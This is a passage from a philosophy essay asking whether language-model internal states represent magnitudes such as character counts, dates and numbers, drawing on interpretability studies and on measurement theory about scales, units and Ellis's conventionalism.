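Training on human ratings further pushes a model to match the world, because people can penalise false answers. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would still be the most probable continuation of a sentence about Poland's capital, so a purely predictive model that gave this answer would succeed. On Williams's view, a model whose training had rewarded true answers would fail if it gave the same answer.

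He suggests an experiment to find out which match a model exploits. Researchers could shift the model's states closer to the real structure and then closer to the structure of word use, and compare how much each change improves its performance. This requires cases where the two structures differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital.

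In the closest existing study, Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed the internal states of two language models towards or away from a city's correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams points out two limitations. Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict, and they did not compare the real geography with a structure based on word use.

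I think we should accept the modest version of Williams's reply, that training on text doesn't rule out content about the world. But his experiment would be less decisive than it seems, because the result depends on which text structure researchers compare with the world. Direct co-occurrence counts are a weak alternative explanation. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their statistics, and the months (excluding the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". We can describe the circle as a representation of the time of year or as a pattern across a large vocabulary. If the time of year and the vocabulary pattern have the same structure, no intervention can move the network's states closer to one without moving them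 closer to the other.

Where the structure of the text differs from the structure of the world, the text's structure predicts what people write better. A sufficiently detailed description of how people write will predict their writing at least as well as the facts do, so a sceptic about world content can keep adding detail until the description is the better predictor. A defender of world content can reasonably answer that a timeline is a much simpler explanation than a description of every use of every date. Barenholtz's results weaken this argument for Llama-2, because word associations already carry much of the information about countries and centuries that probes recovered from the model.

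For magnitudes, the shared-structure objection also remains. Suppose a model correctly answers that Blanche of Castile died before Dante by comparing two states on a timeline. She died in 1252 and he in 1321, so the order of the years is also the order of the numbers. The model's success depends equally on a match with time and a match with numbers. Williams's condition rules out a match with masses, which have nothing to do with the task, but it can't separate time from numbers because the calendar links them so closely.

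### Convergence between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their representations become more alike, even when some are trained on text and others on images, because they all approach a model of the same reality. If this is right, the structure of a language model's states probably isn't just a product of word use.

To test the hypothesis, researchers give captions to a language model and the pictures they describe to an image model, then check whether captions with similar vectors go with pictures with similar vectors. Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched image models more closely.

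*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the usual method inflates these scores. Unrelated sets of vectors look somewhat similar when they have many dimensions and few samples, and some models here had eight times as many dimensions as samples. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to score highly. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly re-paired the pictures and captions many times, repeated the search for the best pair of layers each time, and counted only similarity above what random pairings typically produced.

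This changed the results for measures of overall similarity. On linear CKA, for example, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that compares each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks became more alike in which items are close together, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only in these neighbourhoods. They see it as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it.

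We can learn little about the structure of a scale from which items are nearest neighbours. Among the whole numbers, the two nearest neighbours of 50 are 49 and 51 on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, so two networks could have the same neighbours and still space the numbers differently. The comparison also used general pictures and captions, so it is weak evidence about any particular magnitude.

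Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment would not fix content. It would show that two networks organise their inputs in the same way, but large models might develop similar structures because those structures are useful, whether or not they represent reality. We can construct a counterexample for magnitudes. Suppose one network receives the lengths of several train journeys and another receives their durations, and all the trains travel at the same constant speed. The two networks' states could match perfectly, although one represents length and the other duration.

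Convergence might still be evidence of a common cause, since word counts alone can't explain the structure of a network trained only on images. That cause could be the physical world, but it could also be what people notice and care about, which influences both the photographs they take and the captions they write. Some of the image models in the comparison, such as CLIP, had also learned from captions. Landau and Keren suggest that researchers spend less time comparing activations in the abstract and more time studying what those activations enable a model to do.

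## Content as what a state is used for

Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first, this person reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. The visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is. But the person's visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so a lack of information can't explain the error. We recognise the error only by looking at what the person does with those states.

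Functional accounts therefore start from what a system does with a state, but they disagree about which effects matter and whether the system's history also matters.

### Role, consumer and task

*Functional-role semantics*, which Ned Block and Gilbert Harman defended in the 1980s, bases a state's content on its causes and effects, especially its part in reasoning. On this view, Claude 3.5 Haiku's state represents a character count because token lengths determine the state and because the state makes a newline likely when the count nears the line width. The content doesn't depend on how the network came to work this way.

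One difficulty is that a role inside the network can fit several quantities outside it, just as the structure of a magnitude can. Harman therefore allowed "long-armed" roles, which include a state's relations to things outside the system. Block argued that this is a two-factor theory, with one factor for the internal role and one for reference. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that Pavlick has proposed a two-factor theory for language models, in which a causal theory settles what the states refer to. Using a causal theory brings back the problems of tracking accounts.

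Ruth Millikan's theory is a form of *teleosemantics*, which explains content by what things are for. In her theory, a state's content depends on its consumer and the consumer's history. In Haiku, the consumer is the part that predicts newlines. It has its present form because it did something useful in the past, and the state's content is whatever had to be true for the consumer to succeed. When the state was at the point for 42 characters, the consumer's response improved the prediction because the line had 42 characters. So the state at that point represents 42 characters even when something else puts it there. The correlation between a state and what it represents can be weak. For example, the predator's state represents bees although droneflies trigger it more often.

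Nicholas Shea's account starts from *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised. If a state carries information about a condition, and this information helps explain how the system achieves the outcome, the state represents that condition. Shea keeps the tracking requirement that Millikan drops, but uses the task to determine which of the many things a state tracks it represents.

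### Selection in a trained network

Functional-role semantics doesn't require selection, so on that view training matters only because it explains how the network got its present structure. Millikan's and Shea's theories do require a process that preserved a mechanism because of its effects. In evolution, organisms with useful mechanisms leave more offspring, but a language model doesn't reproduce during training. Instead, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates how small changes to the weights would affect the model's error in predicting the next token, then adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

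Gradient descent still keeps mechanisms because of what they do. If an attention head helped Haiku predict line breaks, training tended to strengthen whatever made it helpful. Millikan and Shea both allow learning to create functions, and there seems to be no reason to exclude gradient descent.

Harding points out that functions are easier to specify for artificial systems than for organisms, because engineers choose the objective. But current models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and it's unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as another stage. Selection also operates on whole models, since the less successful ones soon fall out of use.

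Learning from a prompt is a difficult case. Haiku, for example, infers a new line width from the lines in each prompt without any change to its weights. We don't have to treat this as a new episode of selection, though, because training could already have favoured heads that find the width of any document.

These theories also imply that a state doesn't always represent what a probe can read from it. Zhu and colleagues could read the number 567 from Mistral-7B's state partway through "5678", but the model used only the digit 7 from that position. For Millikan and Shea, the state doesn't represent 567 unless the model uses that number for some other task.

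### From predicting text to the world

Selection for next-token prediction can easily explain how a state comes to represent a character count, because the characters are in the text. It is harder to explain how a state could represent the year of Karl Popper's birth, since the year itself is not part of the text. One might argue that training rewarded the model only for making "1902" probable after certain words, so the state that helps with this can represent only a pattern in text.

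But functions often involve a chain of effects. A heart pumps blood, which keeps an animal alive, and a full explanation of why animals have hearts includes both effects. Similarly, a full explanation of why "1902" was the right prediction includes the fact that Popper was born that year, because that is why people wrote "1902". The same fact explains why other texts give his age as 92 when he died in 1994. If one state helps with all these predictions, the obvious thing they have in common is his year of birth.

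I find this argument persuasive up to a point. Selection for prediction can produce contents about more than text, but only where the facts explain the model's success. Training would reward a wrong date if most writers made the same mistake, as in the example of Poland's capital. This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasize later training that can reward true answers.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes states that a system uses according to their position in a statistical space from states that it uses according to what they are about. Wu argues that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first acquires the second kind without assuming that the system is already organised to represent things.

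For a character count, these may not be two different kinds of use. Haiku's boundary heads respond to the number of characters by responding to a position on a curve. The heads and the curve also developed together from weights that initially did neither job, so the explanation doesn't have to start with a system that already represents anything.

### Tests for information, use and error

Harding derives three criteria from what these theories have in common. They apply to a network that performs a task and is split at some layer into an upstream part, which produces a state, and a downstream part, which takes that state as input. The state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

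To test whether a state carries information about a property, an experimenter checks whether a probe can read the property from the state on new inputs. To test whether the network uses that information, the experimenter changes the state so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If the network uses the information, its performance should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the change makes the two equally likely, this suggests that the model was using information about singular and plural. If the model switches to "was", the change has probably affected its information about tense instead.

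In the Haiku study, Gurnee and colleagues met part of this standard, because deleting the count's subspace did most of its damage where a newline came next. They also deleted a random subspace for comparison, which Harding considers a sensible baseline, but that comparison doesn't show that deleting the count left the line width and other relevant information intact.

An experimenter can test for misrepresentation by taking an input on which the network fails and shifting the state towards the correct value. In Harding's example, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because a state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If shifting the state towards "noun" makes the model classify the sentence as grammatical, the state was misrepresenting the word.

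We could do the same with the string "@@", which disrupts Haiku's line breaks. We would shift the state to match the number of characters since the last newline and check whether Haiku predicts the line break again. If it does, the state was wrong for breaking lines in prose. In a git diff, where "@@" can be a good place to restart the count, the same shift might make the predictions worse. Harding specifies the task in advance, so the criteria don't determine which task matters.

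Teleosemantic theories disagree about this case too. Harding mentions that followers of Karen Neander's version usually deny that a state misrepresents when the mechanism works normally and only the environment is unfavorable. Haiku's heads arguably do with "@@" what they were trained to do, so on that view the state may not misrepresent. Millikan's theory implies that it does, if the consumer's past success with prose depended on the count since the last newline.

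Harding also criticizes experiments that copy a state from one input to another for assuming that the copied state is correct. Haiku's average vectors reduce this problem because errors on single lines partly cancel out, but an error that Haiku makes on every line of a certain length would remain in the average.

### Comparison with neuroscience

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, divide the evidence differently, into sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. To show why several dimensions are needed, they describe a brain response that seems to represent an apple's ripeness. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones green, the response may represent colour instead. The remedy is to use apples that can be green even when ripe.

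We can apply their measures to the four text lines used earlier to explain mutual information. The state was low for the two lines of 10 characters and high for the two lines of 20. The lines had 2, 3, 3 and 4 tokens. Here *s* is the feature the state supposedly represents, *n* is the other feature, *r* is the state, *H* is entropy and *I* is mutual information.

| Dimension | Measure | If *s* is characters | If *s* is tokens |
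|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: how well *r* reveals *s* | *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Specificity: how much of *r*'s variation *s* explains | *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Invariance: how little *n* matters once *s* is known | 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* given *s*) / *H*(*r* given *s*) | undefined, as *s* already explains all variation | 0 |
| Functionality: whether the system uses the information | an intervention on *r* | not tested | not tested |

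Pohl and colleagues' sensitivity corresponds to Harding's criterion of information, and their functionality corresponds to Harding's criterion of use. Harding also has a criterion for error, which Pohl and colleagues do not treat as a separate dimension. They include invariance, which Harding does not require. Harding does require that an intervention leave other properties unchanged, but that is a rule for a good experiment, whereas invariance is a property of the state itself.

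Invariance is especially important for magnitudes, which often vary together. Disrupting the parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain, makes people worse at processing the number of items in a collection, so the brain probably uses activity there for this processing. But in some studies the activity also depends on how large the items are. It might represent a mixture of number and size, or represent number specifically but only when a task requires it.

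Like mutual information, the measures in the table can't determine a scale. Harding also treats the values of a property as a finite set of labels. To determine the scale, we need to know which calculation the system performs with the values.

### What the line-breaking rule settles

Haiku's last step compares the next word with the space left in the line. Let *c* be the number of characters so far, *k* the width of the line and *j* the length of the next word, including its space. The rule is to break the line if

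$$j > k - c.$$

In the prompt whose missing word is "aluminum", *j* is 9, *k* is 50 and *c* is 42. Since 9 is greater than 8, the line breaks.

Now suppose we assign different numbers to the same states. We replace *c* with *λc* + *β*, *k* with *λk* + *β* and *j* with *λj*, where *λ* is positive. The condition for a break becomes

$$\lambda j > (\lambda k + \beta) - (\lambda c + \beta) = \lambda(k - c).$$

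The two *β*s cancel, and dividing by *λ* gives the original rule. With *λ* = 2 and *β* = 10, for example, the count is 94, the width is 110 and "aluminum" has a length of 18. The line still breaks, because 18 is greater than the remaining 16. No decision changes for any word or line, so this use does not determine the common unit or the shared zero.

It does rule out many other scales. If we squared all three numbers, the rule would compare 81 with 2,500 − 1,764 = 736, and "aluminum" would stay on the line. The rule therefore requires more than order. It also requires equal differences in the count to stand for equal amounts of space, which mutual information could not establish.

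The derivation is the reference's own and assumes that the count and the width share a scale. Without that assumption, we could also add any constant to both the width and the word length, and the constant would cancel in the same way. Because characters come in whole numbers, a slightly uneven scale could also give the same decisions.

The way Haiku produces the count fixes the zero. If the tokens in a line have lengths *ℓ*₁ to *ℓₙ*, then

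$$c = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n.$$

An empty line has no tokens, so the sum of its token lengths is 0. On the altered scale its count is *β*, so *β* must be 0 if the count is to remain the sum of the token lengths. The rule for updating the count would not by itself fix the value of *β*, because adding a token of length *λℓ* to a count of *λc* + *β* gives *λ*(*c* + *ℓ*) + *β* whatever *β* is.

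The unit remains undetermined, because multiplying every token length by *λ* also multiplies their sum by *λ*. Haiku's heads only approximate this sum, so the argument concerns the task that training favoured, not each head's exact output. This is compatible with a functional account, since a mechanism can perform its function imperfectly.

### Adding numbers with waves

A number in an addition problem can be used differently from a count that Haiku compares with a width. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right. The team modelled the state for a number *a* as a combination of nine components: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix, which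 winds around four circles while moving in a straight line.

To test whether the models use the helix, they ran a problem such as *a* + *b* and another with a different first number. They then replaced the state of that different number with the helix's approximation of the state for *a*, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer to *a* + *b*. They compared the helix with the real state, with the nine strongest directions of variation (PCA), with the waves alone, and with a polynomial that uses the powers of *a* from 1 to 9. The table gives the largest effect of each substitute in any layer, as a percentage of the real state's largest effect, for addition and five other tasks:

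| Task | Helix | Waves alone | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| *a* − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| *x* if *x* − *a* = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix has almost as much effect as the real state. Deleting the helix's dimensions also harms addition about as much as deleting the whole state, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order has no such effect. This is strong evidence that the models use the helix to add. The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation for *x*, so the models may use some other structure for those tasks.

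Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as if on a clock. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 27 is at 252° and 15 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, the same direction as 72°, which stands for a last digit of 2, as in 42. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The team couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other models.

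The waves alone have 82% of the real state's effect on addition, and including the straight component raises this only to 86%. But the periodic part may not represent size, because a position on a circle gives a remainder, and remainders on a circle have no greatest or least. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7 and 97 are at the same point, and 9 is next to 0. If a magnitude is defined as something whose amounts can be ordered, the shorter waves don't represent one.

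It is less clear how the model uses the wave with period 100. Its sine is positive for numbers from 1 to 49 and negative from 51 to 99, so a later layer could use it to tell small numbers from large ones. But adding by rotation requires only the angle. A polynomial with nine powers can follow this slow wave closely but has less than half as much effect on addition as the waves do, which suggests that the faster waves account for much of that effect.

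Size must still enter the calculation somewhere. All four waves repeat after 100, so they are identical for 30 and 130. When a model adds 60 and 70, it must use something else to determine that the answer has three digits. The straight component could serve this purpose. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix to decimal digits, which people use for addition because they are more precise than a slide rule. The final digit of 130 is part of a system that represents the number's size, even though that digit alone doesn't show how large the number is.

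On a functional account, the periodic part represents remainders when the model adds, and it helps represent the number's value only in combination with something that tracks size. None of the six tasks involves judging which of two numbers is larger. Such a task would better test whether any of the waves represents size, because any mechanism that uses the waves to compare numbers has to put the numbers in order.

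### Editing birth years and populations

An older study suggests that a single state may be used for several quantities. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) edited Llama 2's states for people and places. For each of six properties, including year of birth, population and elevation, they asked the model about 1,000 people or places. They then looked for directions along which the states varied with the model's answers, whether or not those answers were true.

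Shifting the states along these directions changed the answers. Llama 2 correctly gives Popper's year of birth as 1902, but it gave 1929, 1957 and 1968 as the shift grew. Across 100 people or places not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the answer was 0.84 for year of birth and 0.88 for elevation in the 13-billion-parameter model, but 0.65 for population.

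A rank correlation measures only order, so these results provide little evidence about the scale beyond that. When the researchers edited the model's state for the German town of Zittau, the first step towards a larger population raised the model's answer from 40,000 to 10 million. Later steps gave 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. Equal steps in the state did not produce equal changes in the answer, perhaps because the model tends to output numbers that are common in its training data.

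The edits also changed answers about other properties. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.65 for the target property and 0.53 for the others. In the larger model, the figures were 0.85 and 0.58. Some side effects make sense, since someone born later will usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may also have a generic scale from small to large, which it turns into a year or a height depending on the question.

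If so, the state alone doesn't fix the kind of quantity. The model treats a shift as a number of years when asked for a birth date, and as a number of metres when asked for an elevation. A functional account could assign the content to the state and the question together. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether a shift that adds 100 years to a birth date would add 100 metres to an elevation, or an amount similarly large for elevations. In the second case, the state would represent something like a position within the usual range, with no unit of its own.

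### A network without a history

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turns it into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks and talks just like Davidson, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped him. Theories that base content on history imply that his thoughts are at first about nothing, which many people find absurd.

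The equivalent for a neural network would be one whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match Haiku's exactly. It would break every line where Haiku does. An ordinary copy of Haiku differs because its weights come from Haiku's training, so it inherits that history.

Millikan accepts that Swampman has no thoughts. On Shea's account, Swampman could acquire contents as learning or survival began to stabilise his behaviour. The random network's weights would not change, but the network might acquire functions if people kept it because it was useful. Functional-role semantics avoids the problem because the two networks' states have the same internal roles from the start.

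Every probe and intervention would also give the same result on both networks. So it's hard to see what history adds if we want content to explain how a network produces its output. But the three criteria need a task by which to judge success and failure, and the random network's history doesn't give it one. Someone who denies that history matters has to get the task from somewhere else, such as the researcher's choice or the network's current use.

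### The threat of holism

Functional-role semantics faces the objection from *holism*. If a state's content depends on its entire role, any change in that role changes the content. Haiku's count affects the probability of a newline, which also depends on the planned next word. Teaching Haiku a new word would then change what the count represents, and no two models would represent the same quantity.

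One reply is to require only that contents be similar, not identical. Another is to count only part of the role, but critics ask what makes that part special. For magnitudes there is a reasonably good answer, because any state that sums token lengths from an empty line, and that the network compares with a width in the way described above, has the same zero and the same pattern of equal differences whatever the model's vocabulary. Learning a new word adds a value of *j* but leaves the rule unchanged. This answers most of the objection as it applies to the scale, but it doesn't tell us what the scale measures.

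### Characters and columns

The line-breaking rule and the sum of token lengths both work equally well whether the units are characters or monospaced columns. If the two units always coincide in use, a functional account seems unable to determine which one the network represents.

Millikan and Shea can look further back, at why the rule succeeded in training. If a program placed the line breaks in the training text by counting characters, then the number of characters explains where the breaks fell, and the width in columns was only correlated with it. If the program instead measured columns so that the text would fit on a screen, the width is the explanation. The training data may well contain both kinds of text, in which case the training history gives no reason to prefer either quantity as the content.

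Researchers could also separate the two quantities, as in the case of the green but ripe apples, by giving Haiku Chinese text, where the two differ, and seeing which one the breaks follow. But if such text was rare in training, the behaviour of Haiku's state on it might be a side effect that played no part in why the mechanism developed, so Millikan and Shea could discount it. On a functional-role account, the result would bear directly on the state's content, because it shows what the state does.

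Harding allows that when two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which one a state represents. I think this is the case for characters and columns in ordinary English text. The indeterminacy is limited, because although the two descriptions name different kinds of quantity, both put the zero at an empty line and treat equal differences in the count as equal amounts.

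## Scales and units, and what measurement theory leaves to choice

If we double the count, the width and the length of the next word, Haiku's rule still puts every line break in the same place, so the rule leaves the choice of unit open. The lengths of ordinary rods leave it open too, and for rods, mathematicians have proved how much of a scale the facts determine and how much people have to choose.

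### From rods to numbers

Suppose we have a collection of rigid rods and no ruler. We can still lay two rods side by side to see whether one extends past the other, and we can join rods end to end. We write $a \succsim b$ if rod *a* is at least as long as rod *b*, and $a \circ b$ for the rod we get by joining them.

Bennett and Miller (2023), in *The Conventionality of Real-Valued Quantities*, set out the conditions that the standard theory places on comparing and joining:

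- Of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other.
- If *a* is at least as long as *b*, and *b* is at least as long as *c*, then *a* is at least as long as *c*.
- When we join three rods, it makes no difference which two we join first.
- Adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result.
- A joined rod is longer than either of its parts.
- If one rod is longer than another, some third rod exactly makes up the difference.
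- Enough copies of even a very short rod, joined together, will reach as far as any other rod.

By the *representation theorem*, rods meet these conditions if and only if there is a scale *φ* that gives each rod a positive number so that

$$a \succsim b \iff \varphi(a) \ge \varphi(b) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi(a \circ b) = \varphi(a) + \varphi(b).$$

To construct such a scale, we pick any rod *e* and give it the number 1. To find the number for another rod *b*, we compare several copies of *b* with several copies of *e*. If five copies of *b* extend past seven copies of *e* but not past eight, the number for *b* lies between 7/5 and 8/5. If 100 copies of *b* extend past 141 copies of *e* but not past 142, it lies between 1.41 and 1.42. With more copies, the range shrinks towards a single number. (For a rod as long as the diagonal of a square with side *e*, that number is √2.)

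By the *uniqueness theorem*, any other scale that meets both requirements is *λφ*, where *λ* is a positive constant. Someone who starts from a different rod will get numbers that are all *λ* times the original ones, just as a length in inches is always 12 times the length in feet. Choosing *λ* therefore amounts to choosing a unit. Rizza (2025) explains in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* that once we fix the number for one rod, we have fixed the numbers for all of them.

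We don't need numbers to record these facts. Rizza describes Niederée's proposal to measure a rod by the full list of comparisons between its multiples and those of *e*. On this view, "√2" is just a convenient label for one of these very long lists.

Bennett and Miller argue that the choice of a number system is sometimes conventional too. Suppose any two rods have a common measure, meaning a rod that fits a whole number of times into each. Then fractions are enough to measure the rods, but the real numbers, which also include irrationals such as √2, would work equally well. So using real numbers to measure these rods is no evidence that length is continuous. Fractions fail only if some pair of rods has no common measure, like the side and diagonal of a square.

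### Other scales for the same rods

The uniqueness theorem covers only scales on which joining rods corresponds to adding numbers. But we could use multiplication instead. If we give each rod the number *ψ*(*a*) = exp(*φ*(*a*)), then

$$\psi(a \circ b) = \exp\big(\varphi(a) + \varphi(b)\big) = \psi(a)\,\psi(b).$$

The arithmetic is easier with powers of 2 than with powers of *e*. Rods of 3 and 4 inches then get the numbers 8 and 16, and the rod we make by joining them gets 8 × 16 = 128, which is 2⁷. Longer rods still get larger numbers, and anyone who knows the rule can convert the numbers back into inches, so the new scale records the same facts about the rods.

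On this scale, doubling a rod's length squares its number. For example, a rod of 3 inches has the number 8, and a rod of 6 inches has the number 64. Changing the unit from inches to half-inches doubles every *φ* but squares every *ψ*.

Taking logarithms has yet another effect. Since

$$\log(\lambda\varphi) = \log\lambda + \log\varphi,$$

a change of unit now adds the same constant to every value. The formula for an admissible transformation therefore depends on how we write the scale. What stays the same is the number of free choices, since fixing one rod's number still fixes all the others. A network that stored the logarithm of a length could therefore represent just as much about length as a network that stored the length itself.

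Mathematicians have shown that the number of free choices is usually small. Rizza reports a result by Alper and Narens about quantities whose possible values form a continuum. If nothing in the structure of such a quantity distinguishes one value from another, as with length, and fixing some finite number of values settles the scale, then fixing one or two is enough. Intuitively, these correspond to the unit and the zero. Cameron proved in 1989 that this limit disappears if we measure with fractions instead of real numbers, so a seemingly harmless choice of number system can determine which types of scale are possible.

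### Rods at right angles

The philosopher Brian Ellis argued in the 1960s that people choose much more than the unit. Eddon's *Intrinsic Explanations and Numerical Representations* discusses Ellis's best-known example. We place two rods at a right angle, rather than end to end, and take the distance between their free ends as their combined length. Rods of 3 and 4 inches then give 5 inches.

This way of combining rods meets all the conditions of the representation theorem. For example, the distance between the free ends is always longer than either rod. So there must be a scale on which right-angled joining corresponds to addition, and by Pythagoras's theorem it is *φ*². In the example, 9 + 16 = 25. Ellis called the unit of this scale the "dinch", short for "diagonal inch". A rod of *n* inches is *n*² dinches long.

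If we join two one-inch rods end to end, we get a rod of 2 inches. If we join them at a right angle, we get a rod of about 1.41 inches, which is 2 dinches. Both results seem to count as "twice as long" as each original rod. Ellis thought that only convenience and the simplicity of scientific laws could justify preferring one to the other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conventionalists about measurement want to show that human agreement settles both the choice between inches and centimetres and matters that people had taken to be facts.

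Eddon replies that Ellis runs together two questions. One is which way of combining rods reflects the real structure of length, and the other is which numbers to use. The answers are independent, because either way of combining rods works with either scale:

| Rods of 3 and 4 inches | In inches | In dinches |
|---|---|---|
| Joined end to end | 3 + 4 = 7 | (√9 + √16)² = 49 |
| Joined at a right angle | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 9 + 16 = 25 |

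Eddon accepts that preferring inches to dinches is a convention. But a conventional scale doesn't make the lengths conventional. Whatever numbers we use, one rod matches two copies of another laid end to end, and a shorter rod spans the gap when the two copies form a right angle. These facts don't conflict, so nobody has to choose between them.

This seems a good answer to Ellis's argument from scales, but it doesn't explain why "twice" should be defined by the end-to-end method. *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* (1993), a dissertation written against Ellis, offers a possible explanation. It argues that a quantity of this kind can be combined in only one way, because the way of combining is what distinguishes it from other quantities. In that case, someone who joins rods at right angles and adds up the results must be measuring something other than length.

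An obvious candidate is the area of the square on a rod, which is *φ*². Pythagoras's theorem describes how such areas add up. So we can say that the square on a rod of 1.41 inches is twice as large as the square on a rod of one inch, though the rod itself is not twice as long. This fits the ordinary meaning of "long" better than Ellis's view does.

We can't always settle which kind of quantity a system represents before we settle the scale structure. Rods fall in the same order whether we rank them by length or by the area of a square with the rod as its side. If a system only ranked rods, its behaviour wouldn't show which of the two quantities it represented. We would have to look at how it combined rods.

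Few philosophers followed Ellis. In a later chapter, *Conventionalism in Measurement Theory*, he blamed this on the rise of holism and scientific realism in the 1960s, but remained convinced that philosophy had lost something important.

### Why a count has no free unit

Collections seem to behave like rods. If we put 3 eggs with 4 eggs, we get 7, so the numbers add. They would also add if we scored two points for each egg, since 6 + 8 = 14. Order and addition alone therefore leave us free to multiply every count by the same positive constant, which may be why Stevens classed counting as a ratio scale.

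Counting fixes the constant because a collection has members. We count eggs by pairing them one to one with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a single egg has to get the number 1. When we measure length, we have no similar reason to give any particular rod the number 1.

Once we have settled what we are counting, we have no unit left to choose. A shop with 20 shoes has 10 pairs, and both numbers are correct because one counts shoes and the other counts pairs. Similarly, someone who says "half a dozen" instead of "six" is counting dozens. With length, we still have to choose a unit after settling what to measure. The same rod is 1 inch or 2.54 centimetres long, and both numbers are correct measurements of its length.

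So the kind of quantity a network represents can also fix the unit. If Haiku's state represents the number of characters, one character counts as one, whatever activations the network uses. We can double all the numbers in the line-breaking rule, but that shows only that the rule gives no evidence for the unit.

### Magnitudes without units

People choose the unit of length, but Peacocke (2014), in *Magnitudes*, holds that a rod has a magnitude before anyone chooses a unit, and that this magnitude is as real as anything else about the rod. A flagpole casts a shadow of a certain length because of its height, not because of its relation to the standard metre in Paris. If someone had filed down the standard, the shadow would have been the same.

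Peacocke therefore takes the conditions of the representation theorem to be about lengths themselves, not rods. This avoids requiring a rod for every length we might want to measure. It also makes the type of scale a fact about the quantity rather than about a procedure for measuring it.

To show that ratios don't need units either, Peacocke uses a definition by the logician Dana Scott, who was developing ideas of the ancient Greek mathematician Eudoxus. A pair of magnitudes *x* and *y* has the same ratio as another pair, *z* and *w*, if, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*,

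$$m x < n y \iff m z < n w.$$

Here *mx* is the sum of *m* copies of *x*. To show that 4:7 and 5:8 are different ratios, take *m* = 13 and *n* = 8. Then 13 × 4 = 52 is less than 8 × 7 = 56, but 13 × 5 = 65 is greater than 8 × 8 = 64.

The definition also lets us compare ratios across kinds of quantity. One metre is to 50 centimetres as 30 seconds are to 15 seconds. Peacocke uses this to restate Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, because we can multiply ratios, but it makes no obvious sense to multiply a mass by an acceleration. In his version, the ratio of two forces is the ratio of the masses times the ratio of the accelerations.

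Ellis could still ask which kind of addition the definition uses. If we combine lengths at right angles, four copies of a length make only twice that length by the usual standard, so different pairs will have the same ratio. Scott's definition removes the unit, but it doesn't decide between combining rods end to end and combining them at right angles. Peacocke needs the further claim that lengths have their own way of adding up, independently of any procedure.

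Peacocke also argues that a magnitude is more than a position in a structure. The axioms of Euclidean geometry are true in our space, and they would be equally true in a space where every distance was twice as great. Yet we could detect differences between the two spaces, for example in the forces between objects. He holds that a magnitude's causes and effects partly determine which magnitude it is. This supports the earlier conclusion that matching structure can't determine the value a state represents.

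Peacocke concludes from this realism that we see how far away a door is, but not in centimetres or inches. An experienced carpenter may know at a glance that an edge is about 10 centimetres long, but Peacocke thinks the carpenter first sees the length, as anyone would, and has an additional ability to recognise it as 10 centimetres. Similarly, someone who reaches for a light cord in the dark intends to reach up to a certain height without thinking of that height in any unit.

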